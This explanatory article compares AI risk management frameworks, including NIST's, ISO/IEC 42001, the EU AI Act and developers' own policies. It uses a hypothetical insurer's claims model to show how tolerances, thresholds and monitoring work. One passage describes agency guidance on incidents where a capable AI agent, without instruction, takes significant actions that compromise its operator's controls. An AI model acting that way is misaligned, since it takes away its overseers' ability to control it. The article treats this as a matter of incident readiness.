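# How AI risk management frameworks tell organisations to respond when risks worsen

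## The main frameworks and how binding they are

AI risk management frameworks describe how an organisation should find, measure and limit the harm its AI systems might do. Two are general enough for almost any organisation: the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. The European Union has a law, the AI Act, and a code of practice that goes with it. The companies that build the most capable models have also written frameworks for themselves.

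On paper, these documents describe much the same response to a worsening risk. The organisation decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then monitors the system once it is in use. If monitoring shows the risk growing, someone alerts a person with the authority to restrict or stop the system. The organisation then reports what happened and fixes the cause. The documents differ mainly in legal force. A company can ignore the NIST framework without any direct penalty, but it can lose its certificate if it neglects the ISO standard and be fined if it breaks the EU law.

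### Risk, tolerance and pressure

In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), risk is a composite of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. NIST gives no formula for combining them. The simplest one is multiplication:

risk = likelihood × severity

A hypothetical insurer uses a model to decide 20,000 claims a month. The model denies 2,000 of them, 100 wrongly, so the likelihood that a claim ends in a wrongful denial is 100 ÷ 20,000, or 0.5%. Severity depends on the claim, since a person loses little if wrongly refused the price of a suitcase but may be ruined if wrongly refused the cost of rebuilding a house. If the wrongful denials shifted from suitcases to houses, the risk would rise even though the likelihood stayed at 0.5%.

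Organisations usually manage risks in groups, called risk classes, such as safety, security, discrimination or misuse. The same data can be relevant to more than one class. If the insurer's model refuses valid claims from one ethnic group more often than from others, that falls under discrimination, and an overall rate of 0.5% could easily hide it. NIST lists among the pitfalls of measurement that a metric may "fail to account for differences in affected groups".

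Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives. The insurer's tolerance is 1%, so wrongful denials could double from their present rate before the company regarded them as too many. Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures have been taken against it, such as the 100 wrongful denials that get past the insurer's existing checks. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web edition of the framework's first chapter, takes this definition from an ISO vocabulary. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST describes residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. If a safeguard reduces a risk without removing it, the remainder clearly counts as residual risk under the ISO definition, but only arguably under the other.

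The phrase "ready to bear" is somewhat awkward because the insurer chooses the tolerance, but the remaining risk falls mostly on claimants. NIST acknowledges that residual risk directly affects users and communities. This is one reason it matters who sets the tolerance. A governance body is whoever has authority over a risk, which can be the board, the executives or a risk committee inside an organisation, or a regulator outside it.

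A risk class comes under pressure when the organisation can no longer safely rely on its earlier judgement about it. The most obvious sign is that the indicators worsen, as when the insurer's wrongful denials rise from 0.5% to 0.8% of claims. Safeguards can also weaken while the indicators stay steady, for example if experienced claims staff leave and their replacements approve the model's decisions without proper checks. Use can also grow beyond what the arrangements can handle. If the insurer processes twice as many claims at the same error rate, twice as many people are wrongly denied each month. AI systems are prone to all of these problems because they and their surroundings keep changing. NIST notes that some risks are latent at first and increase as systems adapt and evolve.

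### The NIST framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress had directed NIST to develop it, but the Act does not require companies to use it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classes the framework as non-binding and voluntary in its policy database (*NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

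The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and organisational culture, and applies across the other three. Map covers what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing before release and tracking afterwards. Manage covers ranking risks, allocating resources to them and responding. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and those into 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome in one sentence. The outcome in MANAGE 2.4 is that mechanisms and assigned responsibilities exist to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results do not fit its intended use. The insurer can learn from this that it ought to be able to switch its model off, but not at what error rate or how fast to do so.

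That vagueness is deliberate, because NIST wanted a text that any organisation in any sector could use. It says the actions are neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps, and a company with few resources may pick some categories and leave others. A company can therefore say it follows the NIST framework after almost any amount of effort, and nobody outside the company is responsible for checking how much it has done. NIST warns that using the framework alone will not provide the incentives that risk management needs. In 2023 it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to its own future activities.

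Version 1.0 is still current, but in June 2026 NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried a notice that the agency was revising it. The revision is partly a response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) in the web edition. This instruction will probably most affect the outcomes on diverse teams in the Govern and Map functions. The outcomes on tolerance, monitoring and deactivation have no obvious connection with it, so they may well survive largely unchanged.

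NIST also extends the framework through profiles, which apply its functions to a particular setting or technology. It published one for generative AI in July 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) outlines another for critical infrastructure such as power and water. Its examples include systems that degrade gracefully while alerting human supervisors, and plant monitoring that checks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers verified the system. Such advice would be more specific than anything in version 1.0, but so far the profile is only a concept note of about two pages and an invitation to contribute.

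Anyone looking for newer drafts now has to search for both "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence", because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the first term with the second. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), and Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency modified the day after the order, uses the new term in its title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

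Several NIST documents from October and November 2026 use the new term, but none revises the framework. A draft announced in NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) covers technology risk across a whole enterprise and includes "super intelligence" among the risks to be combined. In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems. NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the revised framework under either name by early December.

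*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), comes closest of the new documents to the subject of worsening risks. Its ten practices, which are also voluntary, fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They are intended for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. An insurer with a claims model is well outside the main audience, although the agencies say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

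### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* in December 2023. The standard is meant for organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. It covers the management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI, rather than any single model.

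The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation first works out its context and the scope of the system (clause 4), then secures the commitment of its leaders and assigns authority (5). It plans how to assess and treat risks (6), provides people and resources (7) and carries out the plans (8). Clause 9 covers monitoring, internal audit and management review. Clause 10 covers improvement, including what to do after a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement). ISO's standards on quality and information security have the same structure, so a company already certified to either can build on what it has.

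Annex A lists 38 reference controls covering areas such as data, suppliers and event logging, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. An organisation need not adopt every control. It compares the list with its own risks and records which controls it has included or left out, and why.

Unlike the NIST framework, the standard allows for certification. A company can hire an outside body, such as BSI, Bureau Veritas or DNV, to audit it and issue a certificate, which it must then pass later audits to keep. Adoption is legally voluntary, though a large customer may refuse to buy without the certificate. ISO/IEC avoid specific guidance on management processes and let each organisation choose methods that suit its own uses. An auditor would ask whether the insurer has criteria for acceptable risk, monitors its model against them and acts on failures. But no clause sets a maximum rate of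 wrongful denials, so a certified insurer could in principle make more errors than an uncertified one.

The standard also became a European one in 2026. The catalogue entry for the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), records that the European standards committee CEN approved the text without modification on 13 March 2026. National standards bodies had until September to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted, but this placed no new obligation on companies. European adoption alone does not give a certified company a presumption that it complies with the AI Act, because the European Commission must first cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

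ISO/IEC 23894, published earlier in 2023, is guidance that adapts ISO's general risk guidelines (ISO 31000) to AI. It contains advice on how to identify, assess and treat risks, but no requirements for an auditor to check, so a company cannot obtain a certificate for following it. The insurer might use 23894 to design the risk assessment that clause 6 of 42001 requires.

### Where the NIST and ISO texts meet

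An organisation that has worked through the NIST framework has already done part of the work for the ISO standard. NIST publishes a crosswalk, a table that lists each outcome in its framework beside the related parts of ISO/IEC 42001. Three rows in the table are directly relevant to worsening risks.

| NIST outcome | Related parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| MAP 1.5: the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances | 6.1.1, the opening clause on actions to address risks and opportunities |
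| MEASURE 2.4: the organisation monitors the system's behaviour in production | 9.1 on monitoring and measurement; B.6.2.6 on operation and monitoring; B.6.2.8 on event logs |
| GOVERN 2.3: executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | 5.1 on leadership; 5.2 on AI policy; 9.3 on management review |

The crosswalk, which NIST made from the final draft of the standard, matches outcomes to clauses by topic. Most rows match one outcome with several clauses, each of which also covers other things. The clauses are also more binding than the outcomes. An insurer that adopts MEASURE 2.4 has set itself a goal, while one certified under clause 9.1 must show an auditor its monitoring records.

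### European law and the code of practice

The EU AI Act is binding law in every member state. It prohibits a few uses of AI and attaches extensive duties to others classed as high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system or places it on the market, and some on the deployer, who uses it professionally. An insurer that builds and uses its own claims model is both. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring or credit scoring,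 and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products under EU safety law, such as toys. As of December 2026, the duties to monitor high-risk systems and report their serious incidents therefore do not yet apply. It is also uncertain whether they will ever apply to the insurer, because the list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention claims handling.

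The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is for providers of models that can serve many purposes, such as those behind chatbots. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the obligations the code covers are already binding under the EU's AI Act. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other providers must show it by other means. The longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter commit to writing a safety framework, deciding in advance which risks they will accept, and reporting serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

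### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

Before the code existed, Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each framework is based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. These abilities include helping to make biological weapons and attacking computer networks. The top rating in OpenAI's framework is "Critical", as Bilge (2026) explains in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI.

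Developers' own frameworks are more concrete than NIST's about what should trigger a response, but they are weaker in that the developer chooses the thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them and can rewrite the framework. Law has begun to limit this freedom. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must give the EU AI Office a framework, and some jurisdictions require large developers to publish one and may penalise them for breaking it. Even under these rules, the developer decides most of what its framework contains.

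| Framework | Whom it addresses | Force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | Voluntary | Nobody |
| Incident practices of NIST, NSA and CISA | Organisations training or evaluating highly capable agents | Voluntary | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services | Voluntary, certifiable | Certification bodies, if the organisation hires one |
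| ISO/IEC 23894 | Any organisation managing AI risk | Voluntary guidance, not certifiable | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Chiefly providers and deployers of AI in the EU | Law | National authorities; the AI Office for general-purpose models |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models | Voluntary to sign; the duties behind it are law | The AI Office |
| Developers' own frameworks | The developer itself | Self-imposed; some laws require publication | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators; authorities where a law applies |

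Leaving insurance law aside, nothing in this table would bind an American insurer running its claims model. The insurer would take on obligations if it sought an ISO certificate or promised a customer in a contract that it follows NIST. Even then, the 1% would be its own choice, because neither text contains a figure.

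## Setting risk tolerances and thresholds in advance

An organisation can set a limit more soberly before anything has gone wrong. If the insurer set its limit only after 1.5% of claims had been wrongly denied, it would already know what switching off the model would cost, and it might well decide that 1.5% was tolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit chosen beforehand can prevent this. The main frameworks all call for such a limit in some form, but they leave the organisation to set it.

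### What the frameworks require

In section 1.2.2 of its framework, NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance because acceptable risk is "highly contextual" and depends on the use. It says organisations should follow any limits already set by their regulator, industry or profession. Where there are none, they should define a "reasonable" tolerance, but NIST does not say what counts as reasonable. It also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance.

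Under MEASURE 2.6, a system about to go into service should have a residual risk no greater than the tolerance the organisation has documented under MAP 1.5. *Map*, a chapter of NIST's online playbook for the framework, suggests identifying a maximum tolerance above which the organisation will not deploy the system, or will retire it early. Decisions on whether to go ahead can take account of stakeholders' views but should stay independent of their financial and reputational interests. If the risk is too difficult to map, the organisation may consider not proceeding. The advice on independence is sensible but hard to follow. At the insurer, for example, everyone with authority over the model works for a company that saves money, at least in the short run, when it denies a claim.

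ISO/IEC 42001 turns similar ideas into requirements. Under clause 6.1.1, an organisation must establish and maintain criteria that help it distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. Clause 6.1.2 requires it to assess the possible consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, and to compare the results with those criteria. Under clause 6.1.3, designated managers must approve the residual risk. A certified insurer would therefore have to show an auditor its criteria and evidence that particular managers had accepted the 100 wrongful denials a month. The criteria need not be numerical. A scale of low, medium and high would probably be enough if the insurer applied it consistently. Clause 6.2 requires measurable objectives, but only "if practicable".

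The EU AI Act sets a different test for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider's measures must be such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider will make this judgement in the first instance, although this is not specified in the wording. The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. With 0.5% wrongful denials and a tolerance of 1%, the insurer could leave its model alone under the NIST framework. If Article 9 applied to it, and a feasible design change would halve the errors, it would have to make the change despite being within its own tolerance.

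Article 9 also requires providers to test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. Providers will therefore need some numbers, but they can choose which. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard that the European standards bodies wrote to support the Act, is unlikely to change that, because it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate clauses on criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex on the objective evidence behind the criteria. The standard was still a draft this autumn, and the listing for the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), shows a public enquiry that ran until 11 November.

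The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice gives the most detailed instructions. Under Measure 4.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, signatories divide each major risk into measurable tiers, defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must exceed the model's current abilities. Signatories describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They must also justify their claim that using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable.

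The code then requires a safety margin that allows for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. If a risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to make it acceptable before proceeding, if necessary by withholding or recalling the model. But the margin need only be "appropriate" to the risk, and signatories may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate", so two companies could follow the same measures and set very different limits.

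### From a tolerance to a threshold

A tolerance describes an amount of harm, which staff usually cannot observe directly, so they need a signal they can measure and instructions for what to do when it reaches a certain value. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to derive these from a tolerance. The paper is written for developers of the most advanced models, but its method, much of which comes from older industries, also works for an insurer.

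The first step is to state the tolerance precisely. Campos and colleagues would prefer to express it as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time, such as less than a given chance of a given amount of economic damage per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, they suggest attaching a probability to a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The insurer's tolerance is that no more than 1% of the claims it decides in a month may be wrongly denied.

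The insurer then needs a key risk indicator, which is a measurable signal of the level of risk. The cheapest is the number of denials that claimants overturn on appeal, but many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. If only one in five of the 100 wrongful denials were overturned, the insurer would count 20 and report a rate of 0.1% instead of 0.5%. It could get a better indicator by having experienced staff decide a random sample of the denied claims again, without seeing the model's decision. This costs more and introduces some sampling error, but it does not depend on whether claimants appeal.

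The insurer also has to choose whether to measure wrongful denials as a share of all claims or of all denials. One hundred wrongful denials are 0.5% of 20,000 claims but 5% of the 2,000 denials, which means that one in 20 people refused should have been paid. A board might accept the first figure more readily. The insurer should record its chosen definition beside the limit, because a later change of definition could loosen the limit without anyone having decided to do so.

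The organisation next sets thresholds, the values at which a response fixed in advance is due. With only one threshold, the insurer would have no planned response until it had to stop. Many industries therefore use two. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") typically requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The insurer's lower threshold serves only as a warning that something has changed and that someone should find out what.

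Finally, each threshold needs a response and an owner. Campos and colleagues recommend that a senior manager own each risk, and that a separate chief risk officer run the process and challenge the owners' decisions. The officer should not own any of the risks, since it is difficult to challenge one's own decisions. A risk register, a continuously updated list, would record the owner, the indicators and the planned action for each risk. The insurer's entry for wrongful denials might look like this:

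| Wrongful denials in a month | Share of 20,000 claims | Response fixed in advance | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% (baseline) | Continue routine checks | Head of claims |
| 140 | 0.7% (warning) | Look for the cause and check more denials before the letters go out | Head of claims |
| 200 | 1% (stop) | Stop the model from denying claims and let staff decide those cases | Chief operating officer |

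One weakness of this entry is that the stop value equals the tolerance. By the time the insurer measures a rate of 1%, some claimants have already received their letters and the true rate may be higher. A company guided by the code's safety margin would stop earlier, perhaps at 0.9%. The insurer is instead relying on the warning to give it time to act.

### Indicators for the safeguards

A key risk indicator shows how large the danger is. Campos and colleagues pair it with a key control indicator, a measurable signal of how well the safeguards are working. If the risk indicator reaches a certain value, the control indicator must reach a certain value too. In their fictional example, a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests. The developer must then maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If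 the developer cannot reach that level, it must pause development until it can.

The tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. Suppose the insurer's model proposes 2,150 denials a month, of which 250 are wrong, and staff who check the proposals catch 150 of the wrong ones. That leaves 2,000 denials, 100 of them wrong, as in the earlier example. The share of wrong denials that staff catch, 60%, is the control indicator. The insurer could measure it by adding old claims that it knows to be valid to the proposed denials and counting how many of them staff catch.

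wrongful denials = wrong proposals × (1 − share caught)

100 = 250 × (1 − 0.6)

To keep wrongful denials within the tolerance of 200, staff have to catch at least 20% of wrong proposals if the model makes 250, 50% if a worse model makes 400, and 80% if it makes 1,000. The insurer should probably set its control threshold above the minimum. At 250 wrong proposals, a catch rate below 44% would push wrongful denials past the warning value of 140, so 50% would be a reasonable threshold.

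The control indicator is most useful when the risk indicator looks fine. Suppose an easy month halves the model's wrong proposals to 125, while new and hurried staff catch only 20% of them. Wrongful denials are again 100, or 0.5%, so the risk indicator has not moved, but the insurer has lost most of its protection. Once the model returns to its usual 250 wrong proposals, wrongful denials will jump to 200, the stop value, without first triggering the warning.

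For a frontier developer, the relationship between the indicators is far less certain. The developer has to estimate how much a given model ability raises the chance of an attack and how much a given safeguard lowers it. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, which might ask what cybersecurity task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. They admit that such links are hard to establish with current methods. They also point out that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer can often stay within its tolerance only by limiting what its models can do.

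### Evidence for the insurer's values

The figures of 0.5%, 0.7% and 1% need different kinds of evidence. The baseline is a measurement, so to defend it the insurer would need several months of re-examined denials, including seasonal peaks such as winter storms. The reviewers should not be the people who built the model or approved the original denials. A baseline from testing before launch would be weaker evidence because, as NIST observes, risks measured in a controlled environment may differ from those that emerge in real use.

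The warning value has to be high enough that ordinary variation rarely sets it off and low enough to leave time for a response. The second condition gives a rough formula:

warning value = stop value − (fastest plausible monthly rise × months needed to respond)

Suppose the insurer's records show that wrongful denials have never risen by more than 0.1 percentage points a month, and it needs three months to measure, diagnose and repair a fault. The warning should then be set at 1% − (0.1% × 3), or 0.7%. If that process took five months, the formula would put the warning at 0.5%, which is the baseline, so the warning would always be on. The insurer would then have to respond faster or reduce its errors, because no warning value could solve the problem.

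The stop value is the hardest to justify, because it depends on how much harm is worth accepting for the model's benefits. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators in other industries have mainly used three methods. Some look at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. Most seem to copy the limits of another industry or country. A few, notably in shipping, have weighed costs against benefits systematically. Copying its competitors' limits would be easiest for the insurer, but the competitors may have chosen them carelessly.

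A better way to set the stop value is to compare the model with the staff who would decide claims if the insurer switched it off, since they make mistakes too. If staff wrongly denied 1% of claims before the model arrived, a stop value of 1% makes sense because claimants would be safer without the model above that rate. If staff wrongly denied only 0.6%, the same limit would allow the model to produce 80 more wrongful denials a month than staff did, and the insurer would have to show that claimants gained something in return, such as much faster payment. NIST asks for a human baseline when a system replaces human decisions, but warns that comparison is difficult because machines perform tasks differently. The model might make fewer mistakes than staff overall, but more serious ones.

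The stop value also doesn't account for severity, so all 200 wrongful denials it allows could fall on people whose houses had burned down. The insurer could set a stricter limit for large claims. According to Koessler and colleagues, American oil and gas regulation does something similar, with tighter risk limits for particularly vulnerable groups in places such as schools and hospitals.

When an organisation divides a risk in this way, it has to divide the limit as well. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. When the regulator combined them, it set the joint limit at 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. If the insurer instead split its single limit into three and allowed 200 wrongful denials each for houses, cars and luggage, it would raise its total from 200 to 600. Campos and colleagues compare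 a tolerance to a budget. The insurer can allot more of the 200 to luggage and less to houses, but the three limits together cannot exceed 200.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The insurer sets its limits on risk itself because it can count wrongful denials. The developer of a frontier model usually cannot count the harms it fears most, since they are rare or have never happened. Developers have therefore mostly relied on capability thresholds. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a limit on the model's score on a set of old claims. Governments also use thresholds on computing power. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

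They see several advantages in setting thresholds on risk rather than capability. A risk threshold concerns the harm that society cares about, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. It can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for different classes of risk, so that a company does not guard more strictly against one danger than against another that is equally bad. It also leaves a company free to find cheaper or better safeguards, since it fixes only the result. Capability thresholds may be too lax if criminals become more numerous or better equipped, and too strict if few people would ever misuse the capability in question. They also noted that in 2024 companies were mostly considering whether a capability could lead to disaster and paying little attention to how likely that was.

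The main counterargument is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There is little data from past incidents, and knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which hold intelligence about possible attackers. Unreliable estimates are also open to abuse, because a company that must show a risk is below a fixed number can choose assumptions that produce that result, which will look more scientific than it is. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or asking separate experts about each step towards a biological attack, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

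The paper proposes combining the two kinds of threshold. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that decision to help set its capability thresholds, which it would mainly rely on from day to day. This seems right as long as test scores are much more reliable than risk estimates. The drawback, which the paper openly accepts, is that the risk threshold only informs decisions, so a company may cross it and proceed if it has other reasons.

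Later work has accepted the practical half of this advice more readily than the first half. The code of practice requires tiers based on capability, with risk estimates as an optional addition. Campos and colleagues object that developers who state no risk tolerance still imply one through their choice of safeguards, but outsiders can hardly work out what it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which builds on their method, repeats the criticism and asks providers to use risk modelling to show that their safeguards keep residual risk below a stated tolerance. The criticism is fair, because a capability threshold shows outsiders when a company will add safeguards but not how much risk the company expects to remain afterwards.

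Another dispute concerns the baseline. When AI adds to an existing danger such as cybercrime, it makes sense to limit the increase, but its size depends on the comparison. A developer might compare a world with its new model to a world without AI, or to one that already contains its competitors' models. The second comparison makes almost any new model look harmless. Koessler and colleagues warned that if companies also counted the models they expected from competitors, each could behave recklessly because it expected the others to. Companies have little settled science to guide the choice. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say the field as a whole lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology is changing so quickly.

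### Whether a framework should supply the number

Critics can fairly object that a framework without numbers lets each organisation choose a convenient limit. Suppose a less careful insurer sets its tolerance at 3%, or 600 wrongful denials a month. It would satisfy MAP 1.5 by determining and documenting that figure. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it would also have to assess the consequences for claimants and get managers to approve the residual risk. The record of who accepted the risk might embarrass the company later, but an auditor could not reject the 3% limit simply for being too high.

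A company may also be tempted to raise a limit because it is about to exceed it. If wrongful denials reached 0.95%, the first insurer might look for reasons to raise its tolerance to 1.5%. NIST expects tolerances to change over time, and sometimes they should, such as when new evidence shows that a harm is less serious than people thought. But a limit offers little protection if the company can raise it whenever the rate gets close. The insurer could guard against this by requiring the board to approve any increase, with written reasons, and by forbidding increases while the rate is above the warning value.

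The usual objection to a single threshold is that it cannot fit every sector. A 1% error rate might be tolerable in a model that sorts luggage claims but would be unacceptable in one that lands aircraft. Regulators' limits partly support this. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances treats a likelihood of one in 10,000 as unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

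Yet the same evidence undermines the reply as a defence of having no numbers at all. The British and Swiss authorities disagree, but both have named a figure. In American aviation, the regulator, not the airlines, set the limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing at one per billion flight hours. Many regulators in different industries share a limit of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death. The reply shows that NIST and ISO would be unwise to print one error rate for every AI system, but it doesn't rule out an insurance regulator setting one for wrongful denials, or different ones for luggage and home claims. This fits with NIST's own text, which tells organisations to follow sector limits where they exist.

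A regulator's numerical limit would work only if companies counted harm accurately. If the insurance regulator set a limit of 1% and let companies count only successful appeals, the careless insurer with 600 wrongful denials could report just 120, a rate of 0.6%, and pass. The regulator would also have to prescribe the counting method and check some of the denials itself. This is feasible for insurance claims, because they are numerous and an expert can judge from a file whether the company should have paid. It is much less feasible for a catastrophe that has never happened, where a precise limit might mainly reward optimistic estimates. The case for numerical limits is therefore strong where harm is frequent and countable, but weaker for the dangers that most worry frontier developers.

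Even for those dangers, Koessler and colleagues agree with Campos and colleagues that regulators are better placed than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. Until regulators do so, a company can at least publish its tolerance and its reasons. The draft European standard could also discourage companies from choosing convenient limits, without setting a fixed number, because it expects a provider to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If most insurers kept wrongful denials near 0.5%, a competitor would find it difficult to defend 3% as acceptable. But if the whole industry performed badly, 3% would look normal.

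## Monitoring systems in use

The insurer's thresholds of 140 and 200 wrongful denials are useless unless someone regularly estimates how many denials are wrongful. The main frameworks all call for this kind of monitoring once a system is in use, but none specifies a method or frequency.

### The monitoring duties

Under MEASURE 2.4 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations monitor how a system and its components behave in production. Under MANAGE 4.1, they carry out a monitoring plan that includes ways to collect users' input, hear appeals, override the system and respond to incidents. Each organisation decides how often to review its risk management process (GOVERN 1.5).

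In its online playbook, NIST gives more practical advice for MEASURE 2.4. It suggests comparing live results with those from testing before release, checking statistically whether inputs or outputs have shifted, setting alerts for anomalies, and checking outputs against the correct answers as these become known. All of this would suit the insurer, but the company would still have to work out for itself how often to check and how much change is acceptable.

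ISO/IEC require organisations to make these choices but don't prescribe the answers. Under clause 9.1, a certified organisation must determine what to monitor, which methods to use, when to measure and when to evaluate the results, and it must keep evidence of those results. An auditor could fault the insurer for having no schedule or for ignoring the one it has, but would find it harder to object to a schedule of one review a year. The auditor's best argument would be that the methods must "ensure valid results", which a single review of 240,000 decisions might not do.

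An organisation that adopts control A.6.2.6 documents how it will monitor, repair, update and support the AI system in operation. Under A.6.2.8, it keeps event logs at least while the system is in use. The insurer could leave out either control if it recorded its reasons, but omitting the logs would be unwise because someone re-examining a denial from March needs to see the claim as the model received it.

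The AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty only for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, a provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Waiting for complaints would presumably not count as active. The provider needs a written monitoring plan, and the monitoring must be proportionate to the risk. The article does not prescribe a method or an interval, but the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the plan, which may narrow the choice of methods.

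The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. This six-month minimum is the only fixed period in any of these duties, and it applies to storing logs rather than checking the system. A person who challenges a decision after eight months might find the log gone, unless another law required the deployer to keep it.

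Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists no later date for its chapter. The article has no practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. Even then, it probably won't apply to the insurer. The law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used solely for claims management from the high-risk insurance category.

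### What practitioners say they lack

The detail is missing partly because practitioners have not agreed on methods. In April and May 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three virtual workshops on monitoring AI after deployment. The first two brought together 33 specialists from federal agencies and 26 from universities, civil society and industry. The third, for members of NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. Staff also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and staff did the same with extracts from the papers.

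Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They put total attendance at over 250, although the three figures add up to 216. They divide monitoring into six categories, which would apply to the insurer roughly as follows:

| Category | What the organisation checks | What the insurer might check |
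|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | How many denials are wrong |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Whether claims pile up after a storm |
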